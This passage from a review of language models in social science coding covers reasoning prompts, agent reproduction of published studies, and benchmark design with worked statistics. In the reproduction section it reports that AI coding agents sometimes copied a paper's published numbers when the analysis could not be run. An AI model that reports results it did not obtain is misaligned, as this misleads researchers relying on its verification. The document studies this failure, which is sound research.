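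The results for small models were erratic. A strategy that explores several branches of reasoning cut GPT-4o-mini's score on news topics from 82.8 to 48.0, but raised Qwen3-8B's score on sarcasm from 32.0 to 67.7. Qwen3-8B's original accuracy on sarcasm was worse than random guessing between the task's two labels. The model probably overused one label, so some of the gain may have come from using it less often.

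Models with a reasoning mode that can be switched on and off allow a cleaner comparison. In *Task Complexity Matters* (2026), switching reasoning on improved the labelling of fine-grained emotions in 12 of 14 comparisons. On simpler sentiment tasks, it worsened results in 36 to 57 per cent of comparisons. *GTA* (2025) reports more consistent benefits for one model with 4 billion parameters, whose accuracy rose from 51 to 58 per cent on emotions and from 80 to 90 per cent on news topics.

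Step-by-step reasoning can improve a model's labels and still leave a researcher with the wrong answer. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) tested models on tweets about abortion, 67.5 per cent of which opposed it according to the gold labels. Mistral's estimate was 43.9 per cent with a neutral prompt and 53.9 per cent with step-by-step reasoning. The second estimate was the closest from any combination of model and prompt, but it was still 13.6 points too low.

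There is much less evidence on expert categories. When He and colleagues tested richer codebooks for political events, they also tried adding an instruction to reason step by step, but this did not improve results over the codebook alone. Maggini and colleagues found that explicit rules often worked better than step-by-step prompts. However, *MDAF* (2026), which proposes different kinds of reasoning for different parts of foreign policy coding, cites work by Halterman and Keith as a sign that step-by-step reasoning could help with complex codebooks.

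Whether reasoning should help depends on why the model failed. A model that overlooks an exclusion might catch it by checking each rule in turn. But if the codebook never explains what the expert means by a category, the model can reason only from the word's everyday meaning, and longer reasoning may just produce a better argument for the wrong label. The models that He and colleagues tested had detailed rules to work through and still did not benefit from reasoning, but they were small. None of these studies compares a leading 2026 model with and without reasoning as it applies an expert's codebook, so it remains unclear whether the best models would benefit.

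Reasoning may matter more when the model has to produce an answer instead of choosing one. It raised GPT-4.1's score from 25 to 40 per cent on the image questions without options, but slightly lowered it on those with options. However, GPT-4o gained nothing on the questions without options. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) tested another open-ended task, working out which causes and effects a text describes. Claude Opus 4.5 had an F1 of 0.50 on the quarter of texts where it reasoned least and 0.58 on the quarter where it reasoned most. The texts in the two groups differed, so the extra reasoning may not explain the higher score.

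### Reproducing published analyses

Models have made their clearest progress in reproducing the numbers in a published study from its original data, a task that is long but easy to check. People find this slow. *REPRO-Bench* (2025) mentions one project in which 347 social scientists reproduced 110 papers. The paper tested how well AI agents, which are models that can run programs and work through many steps, could judge whether the results of social science papers were reproducible. The best agent was right 36.6 per cent of the time.

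A low score on such a test can come from a weak agent or from broken code in the original materials. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, separated these causes by including only results they had reproduced three times themselves, plus ten that could not be reproduced because data or code was missing. The 221 tasks came from 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication. The researchers removed titles and authors' names, and tested Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex.

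| What the agent received | Claude Code, all tasks | Codex, all tasks | Claude Code, impossible tasks | Codex, impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 93.4% | 62.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Code, data and the paper | 94.5% | 65.4% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| The same, with a prompt to match the paper's results | 94.1% | 74.1% | 70.0% | 60.0% |

Claude Code got every task right for 78 per cent of the papers, compared with 36 per cent for Codex. Codex often failed to fix problems such as missing software packages or file paths that worked only on the original author's computer. The agents did no better on papers published before their training data ended than on later ones, so memorization is unlikely to explain the results.

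The last two columns of the table matter most to anyone who wants to use an agent to check published results. Agents given the paper sometimes copied its numbers when they should have reported that the analysis could not be run. Prompting the agents to match the paper's results made Codex do worse on these impossible tasks, but Claude Code did slightly better with that prompt than with the paper alone. Alizadeh and colleagues present the prompt as a further danger, but for Claude Code the paper itself seems to have caused the errors. These percentages are rough because there were only ten impossible tasks, each run three times.

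The agents also had to infer each study's research questions from its code and data, which is closer to interpretation. Claude Code's questions matched 73.5 per cent of those identified by human readers, and Codex's matched 70.0 per cent. But Claude Code found every question for only a third of the papers.

*Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) made the task harder by withholding the code. Agents received the data and a description of the methods, with the results removed, and had to write the analysis themselves. Across 48 economics and political science papers, their coefficients had the same sign as the originals in 75 to 91 per cent of cases, depending on the agent. Always guessing "positive" would have been right in 68 per cent of cases. For the best agent, more than 80 per cent of coefficients also fell within the original 95 per cent confidence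 intervals.

The best and worst of these agents ran the same model, GPT-5.4, in different software. The best one made more than twice as many tool calls as the other agents and used far more text, which suggests that extra work helps when an agent can run its code and see what went wrong. But when Kohler and colleagues reran two of the agents on 20 papers, the results differed between runs by more than 1.96 times the original standard error in a quarter to a third of comparisons.

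Kohler and colleagues used a model to trace the causes of the errors, and it attributed more of them to gaps in the published papers than to mistakes by the agents. People who checked a sample agreed with the model's diagnosis in only 33 of 49 cases, so the exact share of errors due to each cause is uncertain. In one typical case, a paper did not explain how its data recorded political parties. One agent assumed that the code for Democrats was 100, while another correctly guessed 200.

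## How a benchmark for social science tasks should be built

A benchmark is a fixed set of texts, gold labels and scoring rules that anyone can use to compare models. Most tests of how well models label texts have used datasets that researchers made for other purposes, so a low score usually has more than one possible explanation. Two benchmarks from 2026 take opposite approaches to this problem. BenCSSmark collects labelled texts from real research projects, while ContentBench consists of posts that models wrote and helped to label.

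### Twenty-seven datasets from French research

*BenCSSmark* (Chatelain, Ollion and colleagues, 2026) argues that mainstream AI benchmarks neglect social science, and that this harms both fields. Developers work to raise their benchmark scores, so tasks outside the benchmarks get less attention. Popular leaderboards include few social science tasks, and so does a recent survey of benchmarks, even in its social science section.

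Part of the cause is that social scientists report how well a model did in their own project but rarely standardise or share the data. AI researchers concentrate on tasks with commercial uses, such as detecting hate speech. Many social science categories are also created for a single study. For example, Annina Claesson wanted to measure how many of the messages politicians receive are critical, supportive or hateful. No existing tool made those distinctions, so she built her own classifier.

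Chatelain and colleagues suggest that this neglect probably explains why even the best models struggle with social science research. They report no model scores, so for now this is a conjecture.

They define a social science task as one with construct validity for a social science concept or question. In practice, researchers must have used the task in their own work and regarded it as the best available measure of the concept under their approach. This ties each dataset to what Adcock and Collier call a systematized concept. Two datasets with conflicting definitions of populism could therefore both qualify, which is reasonable as long as the benchmark gives the model the right definition for each.

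BenCSSmark has 27 datasets so far, all in French. Six of them give an idea of the range.

| What the coder identifies | Labels | Texts | Period | Coders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reform pledges in party manifestos | 2 | 28,215 sentences | 2015–2024 | One expert |
| Framing of immigration in newspapers | 3 | 1,601 paragraphs | 2000–2019 | One expert |
| Policy issues in political tweets | 24 | 6,386 tweets | 2008–2023 | One expert |
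| Unattributed quotes in newspapers | 2 | 10,633 sentences | 1945–2018 | Two experts, three assistants |
| Political forecasts in radio opinion pieces | 2 | 1,650 paragraphs | 2017–2023 | Four assistants |
| Themes of radio and television programmes | 115 | 2,500 paragraphs | 1982–2025 | 28 experts |

Three principles guided the collection. The tasks should reflect how the disciplines themselves approach a problem, they should vary in period and social context, and the data should preserve each coder's labels where possible. Variety matters because, as Chatelain and colleagues point out, a social scientist would not count progress on framing in today's social media posts as progress on framing in early twentieth-century newspapers. The collection doesn't yet go back that far. Individual coders' labels are available for only five of the 27 datasets, including the radio forecasts.

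### Labels from a single expert

Thirteen of the datasets have labels from just one expert. Chatelain and colleagues defend including them because such labels are plentiful, cover many subjects and come from people who know the material. When a researcher has devised a concept, their own labels may also be the closest thing to an authoritative reading of it.

The drawback is that nobody can calculate agreement from one person's labels, so the expert's own mistakes stay hidden. Suppose the question is yes-or-no and the expert mislabels a share e of the texts, independently of the model's mistakes. A model whose true accuracy is a will then have

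measured accuracy = e + a(1 − 2e)

When e is 10 per cent, a model with a true accuracy of 95 per cent scores 86 per cent, and one with a true accuracy of 85 per cent scores 78 per cent. The better model still scores higher, but both scores are below the true accuracy and the gap shrinks from 10 points to 8.

Researchers can use one expert's labels to rank models, but not to tell whether a model codes as well as a second expert would. Even the ranking is unreliable if a model makes the same mistakes as the expert. For example, a classifier fine-tuned on thousands of the same expert's labels may learn that person's habits and score higher than a model that applies the concept better.

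This takes little work to fix. A second specialist could label 200 randomly chosen texts, and the original expert could label the same 200 again some months later. For the manifesto pledges, that would mean recoding less than 1 per cent of the sentences. The second specialist's labels would show whether someone else can apply the concept, and the repeated labels would show how consistent the expert is. If two people agree on 80 per cent of the 200 texts, the margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points.

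### A thousand synthetic posts

*Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026) introduces ContentBench, a public collection of coding tasks. Each subject area has its own track, with numbered versions so that researchers can compare later models on the same texts. The first track has 1,000 invented social media posts about academic papers. The coder sorts them into sarcastic critique, genuine critique, genuine praise, neutral questions, and statements about standard procedure.

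GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each wrote half the posts. Their prompt named a category and asked for a post that would be easy for a human expert but hard for a language model. The same two models and Claude Opus 4.1 then labelled every post independently, and Haman kept only those on which all three agreed. Haman also read all 1,000 posts with their labels to catch obvious mistakes. Using invented posts avoids the legal and ethical problems of republishing what real people wrote.

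Half the posts form a core set with 100 in each category. The other half are all sarcastic posts that Haman chose because GPT-3.5 Turbo had mislabelled them. In September 2025, 59 models, most of them cheap, coded all the posts using a fixed prompt with a one-line definition of each category.

| Model | Macro-F1, core posts | Hard sarcasm recognised | Agreement, all posts | Cost of 50,000 posts |
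|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | 0.996 | 100% | 99.8% | $5.10 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.990 | 99% | 99.0% | $5.03 |
| GLM 4 32B | 0.986 | 99% | 98.7% | $1.47 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.968 | 100% | 98.4% | $2.39 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.808 | 26% | 54.5% | $2.31 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.717 | 5% | 40.5% | $0.98 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.742 | 4% | 40.3% | $0.30 |

Sarcasm accounts for most of the differences. On average, the 59 models recognised 52 per cent of the sarcastic core posts, compared with 93 to 96 per cent of those in the other categories. One sarcastic post gushes over a study in which two minutes of mindfulness raised exam results by 0.8 points out of 100, with a p-value of 0.049. Recognising the sarcasm requires knowing that this is a weak result. Only 11 models recognised it, and the others took the post for genuine praise.

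The agreement figure for all posts can mislead because 600 of the 1,000 posts are sarcastic. A coder who answered "sarcastic critique" every time would score 60 per cent and beat 25 of the 59 models. Haman recommends reading the overall figure alongside the separate scores for sarcastic and non-sarcastic posts.

### Whether agreement with a jury shows that models can replace people

Haman accepts that one track can't settle the question in the title. It could hardly do so, because no human coders labelled the posts independently. Haman's own check was not blind, since the labels were already attached.

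Most of the labels are probably correct. A model was told to write praise, for example, and three models then labelled the post as praise. But people don't write real posts to fit a codebook. One might praise a paper's data, mock its conclusion and end with a question. The jury agreed on 500 of the 518 candidate posts for the core set, or 96.5 per cent, whereas the trained students in the study by Gilardi and colleagues agreed on 79 per cent of their labels for real texts. The unanimity rule can't have removed much ambiguity from the core posts, because the models had written them with so little.

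The three models on the jury could also all misapply a category in the same way. The wrong labels would then remain unless Haman noticed, and a person who coded those posts correctly would lose points. The five highest-scoring models all come from Google and OpenAI, whose larger models wrote the posts and were part of the jury. Similarity between models from the same company can't fully explain the scores, though, since GPT-5 Nano did very badly and GLM 4 32B, from the Chinese company Zhipu, came sixth.

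ContentBench is most useful for ruling models out. If a model fails on posts that were easy for three stronger models, a researcher has good reason not to trust it with sarcasm in real posts. Passing is much weaker evidence that a model can be trusted. Adding human coders to this track would help only a little, because a model that beat them would just have matched other models more closely than people did. Testing whether models can replace human coders requires real texts labeled by people, which Haman plans for later tracks.

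The results support Haman's warning about older studies. GPT-3.5 Turbo matched 79.6 per cent of the core labels, while the best cheap models two years later matched nearly 100 per cent. The sarcasm-only half can't be used for a fair comparison because Haman selected it based on GPT-3.5 Turbo's failures.

### Keeping the answers out of the training data

A public benchmark becomes less informative once its contents enter a model's training data. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) finds no agreed definition of contamination and traces the risk from a model's initial training through fine-tuning to its use after release. For coding tasks, contamination is much more serious when the model has seen the labels as well as the texts, because it can then simply repeat them. Having seen only the texts may help it understand them a little better.

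One way to look for contamination is to compare a model's scores on datasets released before and after its training data was collected. *Task Contamination* (Li and Flanigan, 2023) did this for GPT-3 models and several open models. The models did better on the older datasets, even after adjustment for difficulty. On classification tasks that could not have been in the training data, their improvement over always choosing the most common label was rarely statistically significant. Today's models are far stronger, so that last result is out of date, but the method still works for any model with a known training cutoff.

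The test sets that Ziems and colleagues used have been public for years, so models may have been trained on them. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* reran 18 of those tasks in 2026 with 19 general-purpose models and could not exclude contamination. On dialect features, the best of these models had a macro-F1 of 59.8, up from 32.9 for the best model in the original study. The improvement could come from better reading, exposure to the answers, or both. On empathy, the best score was 31.4, below both chance and the original 35.9, even though that dataset dates from 2020, so publishing a dataset doesn't ensure that models learn its labels.

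Keeping the test texts private is the simplest protection. BenCSSmark is currently closed, but for other reasons: newspapers own some of its texts, and others may identify people. However, outsiders can't check the labels in a closed benchmark, and the texts are no longer private once someone sends them to a commercial model for testing.

A better benchmark would have one public set of labelled texts for development and would score models on new texts, collected after their training cutoffs and coded under the same codebook. The benchmark's owners could release each batch of test texts once they had replaced it. They would have to pay for new texts to be coded every year, and one year's news may be harder to code than another's. Running the same open model, with unchanged weights, on every batch would show how much the difficulty had changed.

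### The codebook and the people who apply it

A benchmark should use codebooks from real studies. ContentBench uses one-line definitions, which keep costs down by limiting each post to about 295 tokens, but they test whether a model recognises sarcasm more than whether it can apply detailed rules. Real codebooks are longer and many have faults, so a benchmark's builders need to find the faults before using the codebooks to score models.

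Tai and Li use a model's errors to find the labels it confuses most, then read five to ten texts from each group of errors. For each text, they decide whether the model broke a clear rule, the gold label is wrong or inconsistent, the codebook needs clearer wording, or the researchers face a new decision about the concept itself. They rewrite the codebook only to fix recurring faults in its wording, and test the new version on other texts.

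Using Hunter's codebook on credit claiming by European politicians, a model labelled 70 statements as merely descriptive, and 29 of them had a different gold label. The codebook classed statements about what Europe "must" or "should" do as merely descriptive, but elsewhere it allowed politicians to give credit for future actions. After Tai and Li resolved this conflict, the F1 for statements that share credit rose from 0.59 to 0.65 on new texts. Rewording a codebook can't fix inconsistent gold labels, such as those in the Pakistan data, where nearly identical reports of security forces destroying suspected militants' houses were labelled differently.

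The benchmark should also keep every coder's label. Suppose three of five coders label a tweet white grievance and two label it a stereotype. If the benchmark stores only the majority label, a model that answers "stereotype" gets no credit, exactly like one that answers "irony". With all five labels, each answer can score the share of coders who chose it:

grievance = 0.6, stereotype = 0.4, irony = 0

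No answer can score above 0.6 on this tweet, so researchers can also use the data to work out how much of a model's shortfall was avoidable. Having several people code each text costs more. With money for 1,500 labels, a researcher can have 1,500 texts coded once or 500 coded three times. A model also gets credit for matching a careless coder, so someone still has to check the labels for obvious mistakes.

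A benchmark should compare models with both trained generalists and specialists in the subject. The doctoral students in the study by Nakamura and colleagues received no training, so they worked from the same instructions as the models. In another study that they cite, the coders first labelled 20 texts and settled their disagreements, which may have improved agreement but also gave them information that the models lacked. A benchmark could combine both approaches by recording every decision from the coders' discussions and testing models with and without those notes. The difference in scores would show how much unwritten rules had lowered a model's performance.

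Generalists show how well a careful person can apply the codebook, while specialists can show whether the codebook captures the concept. Specialists are expensive, but they still need to label more than a token number of texts. If two of them agree on 80 per cent of 20 texts, the margin of error on that figure is about 18 percentage points.

### Baselines, prompts and what else to score

Every comparison should include a fine-tuned classifier because it shows whether the texts contain patterns that a prompted model has missed. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, the RoBERTa scores from the original study were still higher than those of the best prompted model of 2026 on 9 of 17 tasks. On four of the nine, the lead was under 3 points, which chance could easily produce with 500 texts or fewer. Including a fine-tuned classifier requires more labelled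 texts for training.

If the prompt contains labelled examples, a much simpler baseline that copies labels from similar examples is also useful. Mishra and colleagues added the 20 most similar training texts to Mistral-7B's codebook prompt for the Pakistan data, which raised its weighted F1 from 0.55 to 0.77. They then gave each report the most common label among its nearest neighbours, without using Mistral. On the two datasets where examples had helped substantially, this method recovered 74 to 93 per cent of the gain. Without that comparison, a researcher might have concluded that the model had learned the concept from its examples.

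Haman's single fixed prompt prevents people from searching for a wording that suits their favourite model, but that prompt may suit one model better than another. A benchmark could fix five wordings in advance and report both the average and the range. In the 2026 rerun of the tasks from Ziems and colleagues, even adding one line asking for a confidence score typically moved a model's accuracy on a task up or down by 1.7 points. Running five prompts costs five times as much, but this is still cheap at ContentBench's prices.

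Like the swapped-label tests, the benchmark should also change some definitions to check whether the model's labels change to match. However, the changes should be ones that a researcher might make. People should also code the data using the altered definitions, so that nobody mistakes a confusing instruction for a fault in the model.

Tai and Li offer a rule for the number of texts. If a new rule corrects c labels out of n and spoils none, accuracy rises by c/n, with a standard error of about √c/n. The usual standard for a reliable test requires the improvement to be 2.8 standard errors, so √c must be at least 2.8 and c must be about 8. If the rule matters for a share p of the texts under a label, then

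texts needed under that label = 8 / p

A rule that affects 8 per cent of them therefore needs about 100. This is the best case, because most revisions also introduce some new errors.

Finally, accurate labels can still produce a false conclusion, so each dataset should come with a comparison the original researchers cared about, such as one party's share of pledges against another's. The benchmark would report how much a model's labels change that result. Measuring this change takes more texts than measuring accuracy. If a model mislabels 10 per cent of the texts, the change can be measured to within about 5.5 points with 250 texts per group, or 1.8 points with 2,500. Some of BenCSSmark's datasets are large enough for this. The result from human labels may also be wrong, so the benchmark should report the uncertainty in that result.

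### Separating expert definitions from long texts

A benchmark can separate the effect of an expert's definition from that of a long text by testing both expert and everyday definitions on short and long texts. For example, it could have models judge whether news reports about public gatherings describe protests. Half the prompts would use an everyday definition of a protest, as any public gathering that expresses a political view. The other half would use a rule like CAMEO's, which excludes gatherings in support of a policy. Each report would come in two versions, one with only the sentences about the gathering and one with the whole article.

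Many of the reports must describe supportive crowds, because the two definitions differ only on those. Specialists should set the gold labels for each version separately, because the short version may leave out whether the crowd supported the policy. Nobody should code both versions of the same report.

Here are invented accuracy scores for one model, with 500 texts in each cell.

| | Short text | Long text |
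|---|---|---|
| Everyday definition | 90% | 86% |
| Expert definition | 78% | 66% |

The cost of the expert definition is its average effect over the two lengths, and the cost of length is its average effect over the two definitions:

definition = [(90 − 78) + (86 − 66)] / 2 = 16 points

length = [(90 − 86) + (78 − 66)] / 2 = 8 points

A study that compared only short texts under everyday definitions with long texts under expert ones would have found a 24-point gap but could not have separated the effect of text length from that of the definition. The table also shows that length lowers scores by 4 points under the everyday definition and 12 under the expert one, so each difficulty makes the other worse.

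Trained generalists should code the same four cells. If the expert definition lowers their accuracy by 8 points, then half of the model's 16-point loss comes from a difficulty that people share. To study missing facts as well, a researcher could add a short background note to half of the prompts and measure how much it helps.

BenCSSmark comes close to testing how text length affects scores. It labels whether the abstracts of social science papers discuss gender, both by sentence and by paragraph. But two experts coded the sentences and only one coded the paragraphs, so a difference in scores might reflect the coders rather than the length. Synthetic texts could help, since a model can write short and long versions of the same report that differ in little else.

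### How many texts, and how many concepts

The margin of error at the usual 95 per cent level depends on the accuracy and the number of texts. For a model that labels 70 per cent of 500 texts correctly, it is

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) = 0.040

The interval is therefore about 66 to 74 per cent. To halve the margin, the benchmark would need four times as many texts.

| Texts | Margin of error at 70% accuracy |
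|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.0 points |
| 500 | ±4.0 points |
| 1,000 | ±2.8 points |
| 2,000 | ±2.0 points |

Two models are easier to compare when they code the same texts, because only the texts that one gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference in their accuracy. If 50 of 500 texts fall into this group, the margin of error for the difference is about 2.8 percentage points.

In the example above, the drops in performance from the expert definition and from length each have a margin of error of about 3.4 points, if the four cells are treated as separate samples. The 8-point difference between the two effects of length has a margin of 6.8 points, so it is only just distinguishable from zero.

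Rare labels need separate treatment. If a label applies to 5 per cent of 500 texts, only 25 texts test whether the model can find it, and the margin of error for the share it finds is about 18 percentage points. Many benchmarks therefore include equal numbers of each label, but this can make a model look more accurate than it would be on real data. Suppose a model finds 80 per cent of the texts with a label and wrongly gives that label to 5 per cent of the others. It would be right about 94 per cent of the texts it flags in a test set split evenly between the two, but only 46 per cent in a real collection where the label applies to 5 per cent of texts. The benchmark should record how often each label occurs in the original collection so that users can calculate both figures.

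More texts about protests can't show how expert definitions affect accuracy in general, because some expert definitions may be much further from ordinary usage than others. Suppose the loss in accuracy from using an expert definition varies between concepts with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the benchmark has 2,000 texts for each of the four cells. The table shows the margin of error for the average loss, again at about 70 per cent accuracy.

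| Concepts | Texts per concept in each cell | Margin of error for the average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 500 | ±16 points |
| 10 | 200 | ±7.5 points |
| 20 | 100 | ±5.1 points |

With ten concepts, even an unlimited number of texts would reduce the margin only from 7.5 to 7.2 points. The money is better spent on more concepts, although each one needs its own codebook and specialists. Twenty concepts with 100 texts per cell would give only a rough score for each concept, but a fairly good estimate of how much expert definitions lower a model's performance overall.
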